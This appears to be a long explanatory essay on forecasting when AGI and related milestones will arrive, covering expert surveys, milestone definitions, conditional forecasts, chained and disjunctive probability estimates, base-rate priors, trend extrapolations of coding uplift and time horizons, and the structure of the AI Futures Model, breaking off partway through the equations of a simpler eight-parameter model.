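In AI Impacts' next survey, from December 2024, the two dates moved to 2042 and 2098. Portfolio reports that only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that the answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey found its sample, and this may have made the dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for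 *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent, from April and May 2026. Its experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which puts their overall median in the late 2050s. The median forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues note that its criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

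The large expert surveys still put the 50% date for AI that can do nearly everything people do at work in the 2040s or 2050s. Experts probably expect it sooner now, since all of these answers came before METR's report of November 2026, and the 50% date for every task moved earlier in each of the last two AI Impacts surveys.

### Three milestones that are easy to confuse

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones on the way to superintelligence:

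| Milestone | When it has happened |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

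All three milestones concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone outside the company uses it. The first covers programming, the second all of AI research, and the third nearly all work that people can do at a computer. The first two depend on a choice that no company is likely to face, so somebody has to guess what the company would do. Defining a milestone by such a choice covers the whole job, including parts that no test measures, but gives outsiders no clear way to settle a dispute.

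In August 2026 the project's headline forecast was for an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. In November the headline was that a different milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues record that Kokotajlo had previously given this second milestone a 50% chance before 2029, so the forecast for it had moved earlier by about a year or more. Lifland's median for it went from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Comparing Kokotajlo's November 2027 with the new "2027" would miss this change, because the two dates are for different milestones.

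A change of milestone can also be mistaken for a change of opinion. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence" among people who took its forecasting survey. That is 17 years earlier than Grace and colleagues' 2047, but the project's definition covers only cognitive tasks and doesn't require the AI to be cheaper than people, and its survey was open to anyone interested in forecasting AI. Sarma and colleagues use the similar label "high-level machine intelligence" for an even easier milestone, doing most human professions as well as a typical person. They also apply that definition to the 2023 survey, although it asked about every task.

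### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for a slowdown. Their supplementary notes implied that the dates did, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed that nobody would slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues then made all the forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than guessing how much slowdown to expect.

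In November they instead assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a slightly different condition. If a recession halved spending on AI, for example, progress would probably be slower than is technically feasible, even though nobody had slowed it on purpose.

A conditional forecast is useful for the same reason that the IPCC projects warming separately for each emission scenario. But someone who wants to know what will actually happen also needs the probability of the condition, and the chance of the milestone if the condition fails. If M is the milestone arriving by a certain date and C is the condition, then:

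P(M) = P(M | C) × P(C) + P(M | not C) × (1 − P(C))

Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down much, and a 15% chance if somebody does. If the chance of no major slowdown is 70%, the unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3, or 46.5%. The same view of the technology therefore gives a probability above 50% if the forecast assumes no major slowdown, and below 50% if the forecast is unconditional.

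Rapid progress makes a slowdown more likely, so it is easy to put the wrong number into this formula. Suppose there are 100 possible futures. In 50 of them, AI advances fast enough to reach the milestone by 2027 unless somebody intervenes, and in the other 50 it won't reach the milestone by then anyway. Alarmed governments or companies slow AI down in 30 of the fast futures and 5 of the slow ones, and the slowdown always prevents the milestone. That leaves 65 futures without a slowdown, and the milestone arrives in 20 of them, so P(M | C) is 20/65, or 31%. If nobody intervened in any of the 100 futures, the milestone would arrive in 50.

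The 50% comes from a model that leaves out slowdowns. An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs that figure because it describes what would happen without action. But multiplying it by the 65% chance of no slowdown gives 32.5%, even though the milestone arrives in only 20 of the 100 futures. Forecasters should therefore state whether "without a slowdown" means the futures in which nobody happens to intervene, or what would happen if nobody ever did.

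Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the forecast changes under different policies, since an official can't tell from a 20% estimate alone whether any action would change it. Forecasters need to define the conditions as carefully as the milestone. Otherwise, when the predicted date passes without the milestone, they can always call some new law or delayed product a slowdown.

### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

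The *State of AI Report*'s prediction of "AGI 2027" leaves almost all of this open. Even the deadline is unclear, because the list covers the twelve months from October 2026, while 2027 lasts until the end of December. Lee notes that the report has a sensible rule for grading itself: a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, not just the easiest. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to meet. A usable version might be:

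> Before 1 January 2028, will a company put on sale an AI system that passes this test? By 1 March 2027, five examiners with no financial stake in AI pick 20 desk-based occupations at random, collect 50 typical tasks from each, and keep them secret. They test each leading system within three months of its release. To pass, a system must do at least 45 of the 50 tasks in every occupation better than a professional who outperformed 90% of colleagues in 2025, at no more than five times the professional's cost. Experienced people in each occupation compare the results without knowing which are the AI's. The examiners settle disputes by majority vote. The question is void if, before a system passes, a law or an agreement between companies stops any of the three largest AI developers from training new models for more than 90 days.

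This definition borrows its thresholds from the Forecasting Research Institute but adds a test and a condition that people can check. The details still affect the answer a great deal. For example, a system with an independent 95% chance of passing in each of 20 occupations would have only a 36% chance of passing in all of them. The examiners should therefore publish the result for each occupation, so that a near miss doesn't look like a complete failure.

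The new question is also narrower than what most people mean by AGI. It leaves out physical work, and projects that take months won't fit into a set of 50 tasks. Sarma and colleagues think prediction markets probably give earlier dates than surveys partly because markets need criteria that people can check, and narrower targets are easier to reach. A forecaster who cares about the broader idea can also estimate the probability that a system that passes the test could do the jobs themselves.

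## Listing the assumptions and giving each a probability

After defining the milestone, a forecaster can list what would have to be true for it to arrive by the forecast date. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% probability that an AI will pass the test in 20 desk-based occupations by the end of 2035. That forecaster probably believes that companies will keep buying much more computing power, that AI will learn to do whole tasks as well as it does short tests, and that no war will cut off the supply of advanced chips. A critic who thinks 40% is far too high may reject only one of these assumptions. The two can discover this only if the forecaster lists the assumptions and gives each a probability.

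### What goes in the list

One way to find the assumptions is to imagine that 2035 has ended without the milestone, and write down the likeliest reasons. The forecaster should then imagine that it arrived in 2029 and explain that too, because people who look only for obstacles tend to miss shortcuts. Each entry in the list needs:

- a statement precise enough to turn out false
- a probability, or a range if the assumption is a quantity
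- the evidence
- who judged it, and when
- what else in the forecast depends on it
- what observation would show it false

Writing down the evidence for each number shows which ones have little support. According to a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, an influential AI forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra came close on companies' spending and the price of computing. But it was far off on how fast algorithms would improve, which Cotra had researched only lightly.

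The date of an estimate matters because opinion about AI can change within months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts of early AGI spread in late 2024 and early 2025, fell out of favour in the second half of 2025, and returned in early 2026. Without a date, readers can't tell which of these periods a probability comes from.

Assumptions also differ in whether they concern a model's parameters or its structure. A *parameter* is a number fed into the model, such as a yearly growth rate, and the forecaster gives it a range. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the computing power used to train the largest AI models will grow by a factor of two to four each year. Every value in that range implies that the growth rate stays constant, which is a *structural assumption*, a choice about the form of the model. If growth stops in 2030 because nobody can build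 chip factories fast enough, every rate in that range will be wrong from then on. Forecasters often test a model by varying its parameters, which can leave structural assumptions untested, so each structural assumption needs its own probability.

A *background condition* is an assumption about something outside the technology, such as that there will be no major war or economic depression. The forecaster can either multiply the estimate by the condition's probability or make the whole forecast conditional on it, but doing both would count the same risk twice.

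### Steps that must all happen

If the milestone needs several things to happen, their probabilities combine by the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃ …) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

The probability of each step has to assume that all the earlier steps succeeded. Leaving this out can change the answer enormously.

Suppose a technology requires ten steps, each with a 60% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Now suppose the forecaster thinks the technology is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a 90% chance for each step, or very hard, with a 30% chance for each. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is 35% if the technology is easy and almost zero if it is hard, which averages to 17%.

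| Step | Chance if the steps are unrelated | Chance given the earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 89% |
| 6 to 10, each | 60% | about 90% |
| All ten | 0.6% | 17% |

Each success is evidence that the technology is easy. The odds that it is easy are 3 to 1 after one success and 9 to 1 after two. A forecaster who gives the tenth step a probability of 60% has forgotten to account for the nine successes that would have come before it.

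Suppose one judge on a panel gives each of ten steps 90% and another gives each step 30%. Averaging their answers for each step and then multiplying gives 0.6%. Multiplying each judge's answers first and then averaging the two results gives 17%. The second method is better when people who are optimistic about one step are also optimistic about the others, as they usually are.

Earlier successes can also make a later step less likely. For example, the assumption of "no slowdown" should get a lower probability if the technical steps have gone well.

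### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, contains one of the most explicit lists of this kind. Its milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is much harder to reach than superhuman AI that is very expensive to run, or cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities.

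| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the equivalent of one person costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
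| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The table shows where a disagreement would matter. Raising the probability of the cost step from 16% to 80% would raise the total from 0.4% to 2%, while raising the probability that no depression will interfere to 100% would barely change it. For the total to reach 10%, the ten probabilities would each have to be about 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that probabilities high enough to give that total would be unreasonable.

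Their result depends mostly on the deadline. The same paper gives the milestone a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders later guessed roughly 3% by 2053. Ten more years would give people longer to build chip factories, make algorithms cheaper to run and recover from setbacks.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that nobody should forecast this way. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the argument with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

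Yudkowsky thinks Silver was probably picturing the last two stages as they looked in 2015, rather than as they would look after Trump had already won primaries. Knowing the chain rule doesn't prevent this mistake, because people revise their views much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one. They are also reluctant to write down 95%, so almost any event will look unlikely if they divide it into enough stages, and a sceptic has a motive to keep dividing. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates before the convention, so the fight Silver had expected there never took place.

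These are good reasons for care, but they don't show that the method is hopeless. The chain rule is a theorem, and one election is little evidence about how well people use it. Even Silver's 2% may have been reasonable. If it was, and the probability for the last two stages together should have been 75%, then the probability for the first four together should have been 2.7%, or about 40% each. Correcting the later estimates doesn't always raise the total, since the earlier ones may have been too high.

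Online shops use the same method to predict sales, multiplying the share of visitors who get through each step of a purchase. It works because they have counted thousands of visitors at every step. Someone forecasting AGI has no such counts, so the errors Yudkowsky describes are much harder to notice.

Sanders answered the objection in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. He wrote that each figure already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that some would have been far lower without that assumption. He also said that he and his co-author had expected early AGI to speed up progress and investment, but he doubted that even a superhuman AI could replace today's kind of transistor in less than 15 years.

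Sanders also replied, less convincingly, that the total is small because he and Allyn-Feuer were uncertain about the steps, and that their critics were the ones claiming to know a lot. But uncertainty about each step makes the total tiny only if the steps are more or less unrelated. In the example with easy and hard worlds, the forecaster is completely unsure which world is real and still gets 17%.

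The most detailed criticism came from a commenter in the same discussion, who asked what the 60% for algorithms meant. Sanders answered that it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. But if the 60% already excludes algorithms that are too slow or expensive, the next two steps, which cover time and computing cost, should have high probabilities once the algorithms exist. They got 40% and 16%. Sanders said he was open to a higher figure for learning speed, and that his co-author was more pessimistic. If the list had included both of their figures, readers would have known about this disagreement from the start.

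The commenter also argued that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, very efficient algorithms could run cheaply on mediocre chips. Requiring success in every area is like estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average by requiring each number to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the right answer is 1 in 2. Sanders replied that conditional probabilities deal with this, which is true if the list allows for compensation somewhere. The commenter conceded that the paper's cost step discusses AI that is far more efficient than the brain. A forecaster can avoid the problem by writing one step for the total cost instead of separate steps for the algorithms and the chips.

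Some readers noticed that the list has five events that could stop AI and none that could rescue it. A race between governments might bring in enough money to cover high costs, or an expensive early AGI might discover how to make a cheap one. Suppose three independent rescues each have a 1% chance of producing the milestone if the main route fails. The total probability then rises from 0.4% to 3.4%. When the main route is this unlikely, most of the probability can come from routes the forecaster considered too remote to list.

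### How the steps look in late 2026

The algorithms step now looks considerably more likely than 60%, given the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic. This doesn't settle the next step, learning speed, where Sanders worried mainly about AI that has to learn from the physical world. He noted that self-driving cars were taking longer to learn to drive than teenagers do, although companies could run huge numbers of simulated cars at once. Most of the progress since 2023 has been in work done on a computer, where an AI can try a task thousands of times and often find out quickly whether it succeeded.

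The 16% for cost looks too low. According to the comment that compared Cotra's forecast with events, algorithms have improved by about 200% a year, so the same computing power achieves three times as much each year. The cost step required a combined efficiency gain of at least 100,000 times from software and hardware. At three times a year, algorithms alone would reach that in ten and a half years. The pace may not last, and improvements in training don't always make the finished system cheaper to run by the same factor, but the target no longer seems remote.

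The same comment mentions a giant build-out of data centres over the past few years, which is evidence for the step on chips and electricity. The build-out is much weaker evidence about robots, which depend on manufacturing and on learning from the physical world.

Nothing has derailed AI since the paper came out, but that changes the probabilities of the later steps only a little. If the risk of war is constant, the 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war rises to about 74% now that more than three of the twenty years have passed. The chance of avoiding derailment by regulation may even look lower than before, since some of the people who expect the fastest progress are asking for a pause.

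If a reader now gives the first five steps 90%, 70%, 60%, 75% and 75% and leaves the other five unchanged, the total rises from 0.4% to 8%, twenty times the original. Even Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation implies more than a 50% chance of something close to this milestone by 2043. The 0.4% was probably far too low even in 2023, because the early steps overlap and the estimate leaves out ways to reach the milestone after a step fails. Critics could find these faults only because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had published a probability for each of the ten steps.

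### Too many routes

TFD's *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. Someone who wants an event to look likely can list many ways it might happen and slightly overestimate the probability of each. TFD notes that people rarely give numbers for these probabilities. They usually just call the case "disjunctive", meaning any one of several routes would be enough, and leave readers to assume that the total probability is high.

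The probability that at least one route works is

P(R₁ or R₂ or …) = 1 − P(every route fails)

For two routes this equals P(R₁) + P(R₂) − P(R₁ and R₂). The forecaster can add the probabilities only if no two routes could both work.

Suppose five research programmes each have a 30% chance of producing an AI that can run a month-long project. These chances can't be added together, since the total would be 150%. If the programmes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But all five might need a reliable way to tell whether a long project has gone well. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone finds one, and that each programme would then have a 75% chance of success. Each programme still has a 30% chance overall (0.4 × 0.75), but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 40%. Adding more programmes with the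 same need could not raise it above 40%.

A forecaster with a long list of routes should therefore look for a single fact that would block all of them and give it its own entry. The chance of getting past that obstacle multiplies every later probability in the estimate.

### A list to copy

No list of assumptions is complete, and the omissions can move the estimate in either direction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* reports that one forecaster's January 2026 median for an Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the same forecaster's median was 1.5 years earlier than that of the model, which left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. An assumption list should have at least one entry for omitted factors like these, even if its probability is little more than a guess.

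The short list below is for the test in 20 desk-based occupations, with a deadline at the end of 2035. The figures are invented. Two judges wrote down their probabilities separately in December 2026. Except in the last row, each probability assumes that the entries above it hold.

| Assumption | Kind | Judges' figures | Evidence | What depends on it | False if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war cuts off advanced chips for more than a year | Background condition | 80%, 90% | Past wars and blockades; weak | Growth in computing power | A cut-off lasts over a year |
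| Computing power for the largest training runs grows 2 to 4 times a year | Parameter | Both accept the range | Published training runs; fairly good | The chance of reaching the standard | Growth is outside the range two years running |
| Skill at short tests carries over to typical work tasks | Structural assumption | 50%, 70% | A few workplace studies; weak | Every use of test scores as evidence | Scores keep rising but professionals still reject the work |
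| An AI reaches the standard in all 20 occupations | Step | 60%, 80% | Trends in test scores; mixed | Whether cost matters at all | No system reaches it by the end of 2035 |
| It costs at most five times as much as a professional | Step | 80%, 90% | Falling prices; good | The final result | Every system that reaches the standard costs more |
| An AI passes anyway, although something above failed | Alternative route | 5%, 15% | Judgment only | The final result | The deadline passes without it |

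Each judge considers how likely an AI is to reach the standard with slow growth and with fast growth, then gives an average rather than multiplying by the growth range.

The first judge's four probabilities for the main route multiply to 19%. The alternative route adds 5% of the remaining 81%, for a total of 23%. The second judge gets 45% from the main route and 54% in all. The two totals average about 38%, which the judges might publish as "roughly 40%" alongside each total. Within the main route, they disagree most about whether test skill carries over and whether an AI will reach the standard (20 points each), so they would do best to look for more evidence on those two questions.

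## Choosing the type of model

The two judges who estimated the chance of an AI passing in 20 occupations went straight from evidence, such as test scores, to a probability. A model replaces that step with a calculation that other people can repeat and argue with. Forecasters of advanced AI mostly choose between three types:

| Type | What goes in | What comes out | When it is reasonable | How it fails |
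|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How long similar projects took, and how long this one has failed so far | A chance of success in each period | When nobody can tell how close the technology is | It ignores all progress short of success |
| Trend | A measure of progress, its growth rate and a threshold | A date | When the trend is well established and the threshold has a clear meaning | The growth rate changes, or the threshold is wrong |
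| Simulation with feedback | Growth in people and computing power, and equations for how AI speeds up its own development | Many possible futures, each with a date | When progress changes its own speed | Guesses and coding errors are hard to spot among the equations |

A fourth type estimates how much computing power the milestone requires and when somebody will have that much.

The choice of model type can matter more than any number put into the model. As of late 2026, a reasonable base rate gives AGI about a 5% chance of arriving by 2046, while extrapolating a simple trend in how much AI speeds up programmers reaches the level of an Automated Coder in 2028. AGI is the harder milestone, but that explains only part of the gap between the two forecasts.

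### Base rates

Suppose someone knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded by 2026. The French polymath Laplace worked on a similar problem when he asked how sure people can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability, p, and assumed at the start that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. For AGI, let p be the chance of success in any one year. The chance of n failures in a row is (1−p)ⁿ, so after n failed years each value of p gets a weight proportional to that. The chance of success next year is the average of p under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

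∫ p(1−p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1−p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n+1)(n+2)) ÷ 1/(n+1) = 1/(n+2)

This is the *rule of succession*. It gives the same answer as pretending to have seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. After 70 failures, the chance of AGI next year is 1/72. The chance of failing for another 20 years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91, which simplifies to 71/91, so the chance of success within 20 years is 22%.

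Tom Davidson explained in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy why this is too high. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Nobody should have believed that about AGI in 1956, because very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The 91% also depends on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

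Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, 1/N. This amounts to imagining one success and N−1 failures beforehand. After n real failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N+n), and the chance of success within m more trials is

1 − (N+n−1)/(N+n+m−1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. For any N, the chance of success within the first N−1 trials is 50%, so choosing N means guessing, as if no one had started the project yet, how long it would probably take.

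| First-trial probability | 50% chance of success within | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Chance within 20 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 1/72 | 22% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 1/170 | 11% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1/370 | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1/1070 | 2% |

To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with several other kinds of achievement. Eleven major goals that scientific fields had reached took a median of 75 years, but this list leaves out the fields that failed. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. The data on conjectures is better, but solving one is less similar to developing AGI. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that the yearly chance of another should be under 1 in 130. Davidson considered these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with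 1/300 as the central value.

### What counts as a trial

A calendar year is a strange unit for measuring research, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year over most of the twentieth century and beyond, while AI research grew by about 11%, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half times as many trials as a year of research growing at the overall rate.

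The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 then count as about 160 attempts, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as about 40. With N = 300, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Past failures and future attempts increase by the same factor, but N is so large that the extra failures lower the estimate only a little. Counting increases in the computing power of the largest AI systems raised the central estimate to 15%, because computing power was growing even faster. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and other inputs that seemed plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

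The starting date can matter too. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since at least 5000 BC. Counting every year since then as a failed trial cuts the chance by 2036 to 0.2%. But technology hardly changed in most of those years. If each year counts in proportion to technological progress, the period before 1956 adds only 139 trials, and the chance is 3%.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's method, called the method useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson used the formula to spread probability over how much work the project might need, without claiming that research works like repeated coin tosses. Davidson also argued that other formulas with similar inputs would give similar answers. A version that required several steps in sequence gave a much lower chance at first, but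 came within a factor of two of the original after a few decades. This is a fair defence, but the answer still depends almost entirely on N, which nobody knows to within a factor of three.

The larger problem in 2026 is that the method ignores how close AI systems are to AGI. It counts six years of rapid progress only as six more years without AGI, so with N = 300, the estimated chance of AGI in the next year fell from 1/364 at the end of 2020 to 1/370 now. Davidson warned in 2021 that the method would give too high a chance for the next few years, since AI systems were then far from AGI. The same omission now probably makes the estimate much too low.

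A base rate is still a sensible starting point for a technology that has shown no measurable progress. For AI, its most useful result is that 70 years of failure are weak evidence against success, since they only reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. Anyone who gives AGI a tiny chance in the next 20 years needs a reason other than past failure.

### Three measures of progress

Unlike a base rate, a trend forecast takes account of progress so far. The forecaster picks a measurable quantity, works out how fast it is growing, and calculates when it will pass the level that corresponds to the milestone.

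The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about 80% of the tasks that take people an hour, though the AI may need only a few minutes.

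Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end. The horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers is much less clear. Of two forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, one chose a month and a half and the other chose ten years. The second horizon is 80 times as long, so reaching it takes a little over six more doublings. At seven months each, these add nearly four years to the forecast.

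The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions other weaknesses. The people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the short ones. An AI that gets better at some tasks can end up with a shorter measured horizon, because the improvement changes the shape of the fitted curve. Long tasks are also expensive to build and time, so measuring horizons costs more as they lengthen, which is when the measure is most interesting.

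The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many tests into one score. Lifland and colleagues assume that the score rises by a fixed number of points each time *effective compute* grows tenfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become since a base year. In August 2026 they estimated that the leading AI scored 161 and that the top score was rising by 15 points a year. The index is good for showing whether progress is speeding up, but no score obviously corresponds to being able to replace a programmer, so the forecaster needs a second estimate to connect the score to the milestone. For example, the team found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, then guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

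*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2 means they get twice as much done. Uplift is much closer to the milestone, since an AI that makes engineers 20 times as productive is already doing most of their work, but it is hard to measure. METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 but thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4.

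### From an uplift of 2 to an uplift of 20

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a trend model with just three numbers. One of its authors, Kokotajlo, estimated that coding uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. After t months the uplift is

1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(t/5)

The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives May 2028.

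The formula uses the excess over 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. If the uplift itself had been doubling every five months, then five months earlier it would have been 1, and ten months earlier it would have been 0.5, meaning AI made engineers work at half speed.

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is a compromise. In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimates of how much AI helps them rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that jump came from one unusually strong AI system, and correcting for it gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo then moved to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the starting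 point is too high.

Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 8 months | June 2029 |
| Threshold is 10 | December 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | September 2028 |

No single change in the table moves the date by much more than a year, because the model needs only four or five doublings. The forecast is much less reliable if several numbers are wrong in the same direction or if the growth stops. As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures Project suggests expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. The uplift surveys cover less than a year, so even a 21-month extrapolation is longer than that rule supports.

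### How the AI Futures Model works

A trend line assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing in the same way. But companies may run short of money, chips or electricity, which would slow the trend, and AI may help to build better AI, which would speed it up. The AI Futures Model tries to calculate both effects. It repeats the same loop many times:

1. Engineers and AI systems write code. The better the AI, the more code they write.
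2. Researchers use the code to run experiments. They are limited by computing power and by *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.
3. What they learn makes AI software more efficient, but each further gain takes more research than the last.
4. Efficiency and the computing power used in training together determine effective compute, which sets how good the next AI is at coding and at research.

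The forecaster supplies projections of growth in computing power and staff. The computer then runs the loop with many combinations of parameter values, each value drawn from a range. If the milestone arrives by 2030 in 40% of the runs, the model's probability that it arrives by 2030 is 40%.

In the first of three stages, AI gradually takes over coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The team set the curve to level off at 105%, because a curve that levelled off at 100% would approach full automation of coding but never reach it. The stage ends with an Automated Coder.

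In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until the AI matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated and how much a shortage of computing power slows experiments.

The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. Its speed depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even with no extra computing power. With the team's median parameters in December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the last without extra computing power, but in 38% of the runs the doublings got shorter.

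The original version used time horizons to set how capable an Automated Coder had to be. Since August 2026 the team has relied mostly on uplift. The forecaster enters the current uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model calculates the level of ability at which AI could do all the coding.

Mistakes in the structure of such a model can shift its forecast by years. The simulation behind *AI 2027* implicitly assumed that efficiency gains never get harder to find, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the speed of progress. It also left out the computing power that experiments need. With one forecaster's median parameters, the replacement model predicted full automation of coding about five years later than the original did. The team attributed roughly three of those years to changes in how the model treated automation and experiments, and the other two to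 revised parameters and slower growth in staff and computing power.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa, who had summarized the AI Futures Model, found it too complicated and too sensitive to one parameter. The model has 33 parameters, and changing only the *doubling difficulty growth factor* could move the predicted date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

This factor, d, is how much effort each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the previous one. If d is 1, every doubling is equally hard. If it is 0.9, each takes 10% less effort than the one before. Suppose effort grows steadily, the first doubling takes six months, and the milestone is 15 doublings away. The total time is 6 × (1 − d¹⁵)/(1 − d) months, or simply 6 × 15 when d is 1:

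| d | First three doublings | All 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 months | 2.4 years |
| 0.9 | 16 months | 4 years |
| 1 | 18 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.1 | 20 months | 16 years |

After three doublings the four forecasts differ by only about five months, a gap that a few unusually good or bad AI systems could easily hide, but by the fifteenth they differ by more than 13 years. Past data can't determine d precisely enough, so a forecaster has to choose it largely by intuition. Mowshowitz makes the general point in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast something accelerates can dramatically change when it happens.

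In February 2026 Kwa published a model without time horizons and with only eight parameters, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two main equations:

S′ = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

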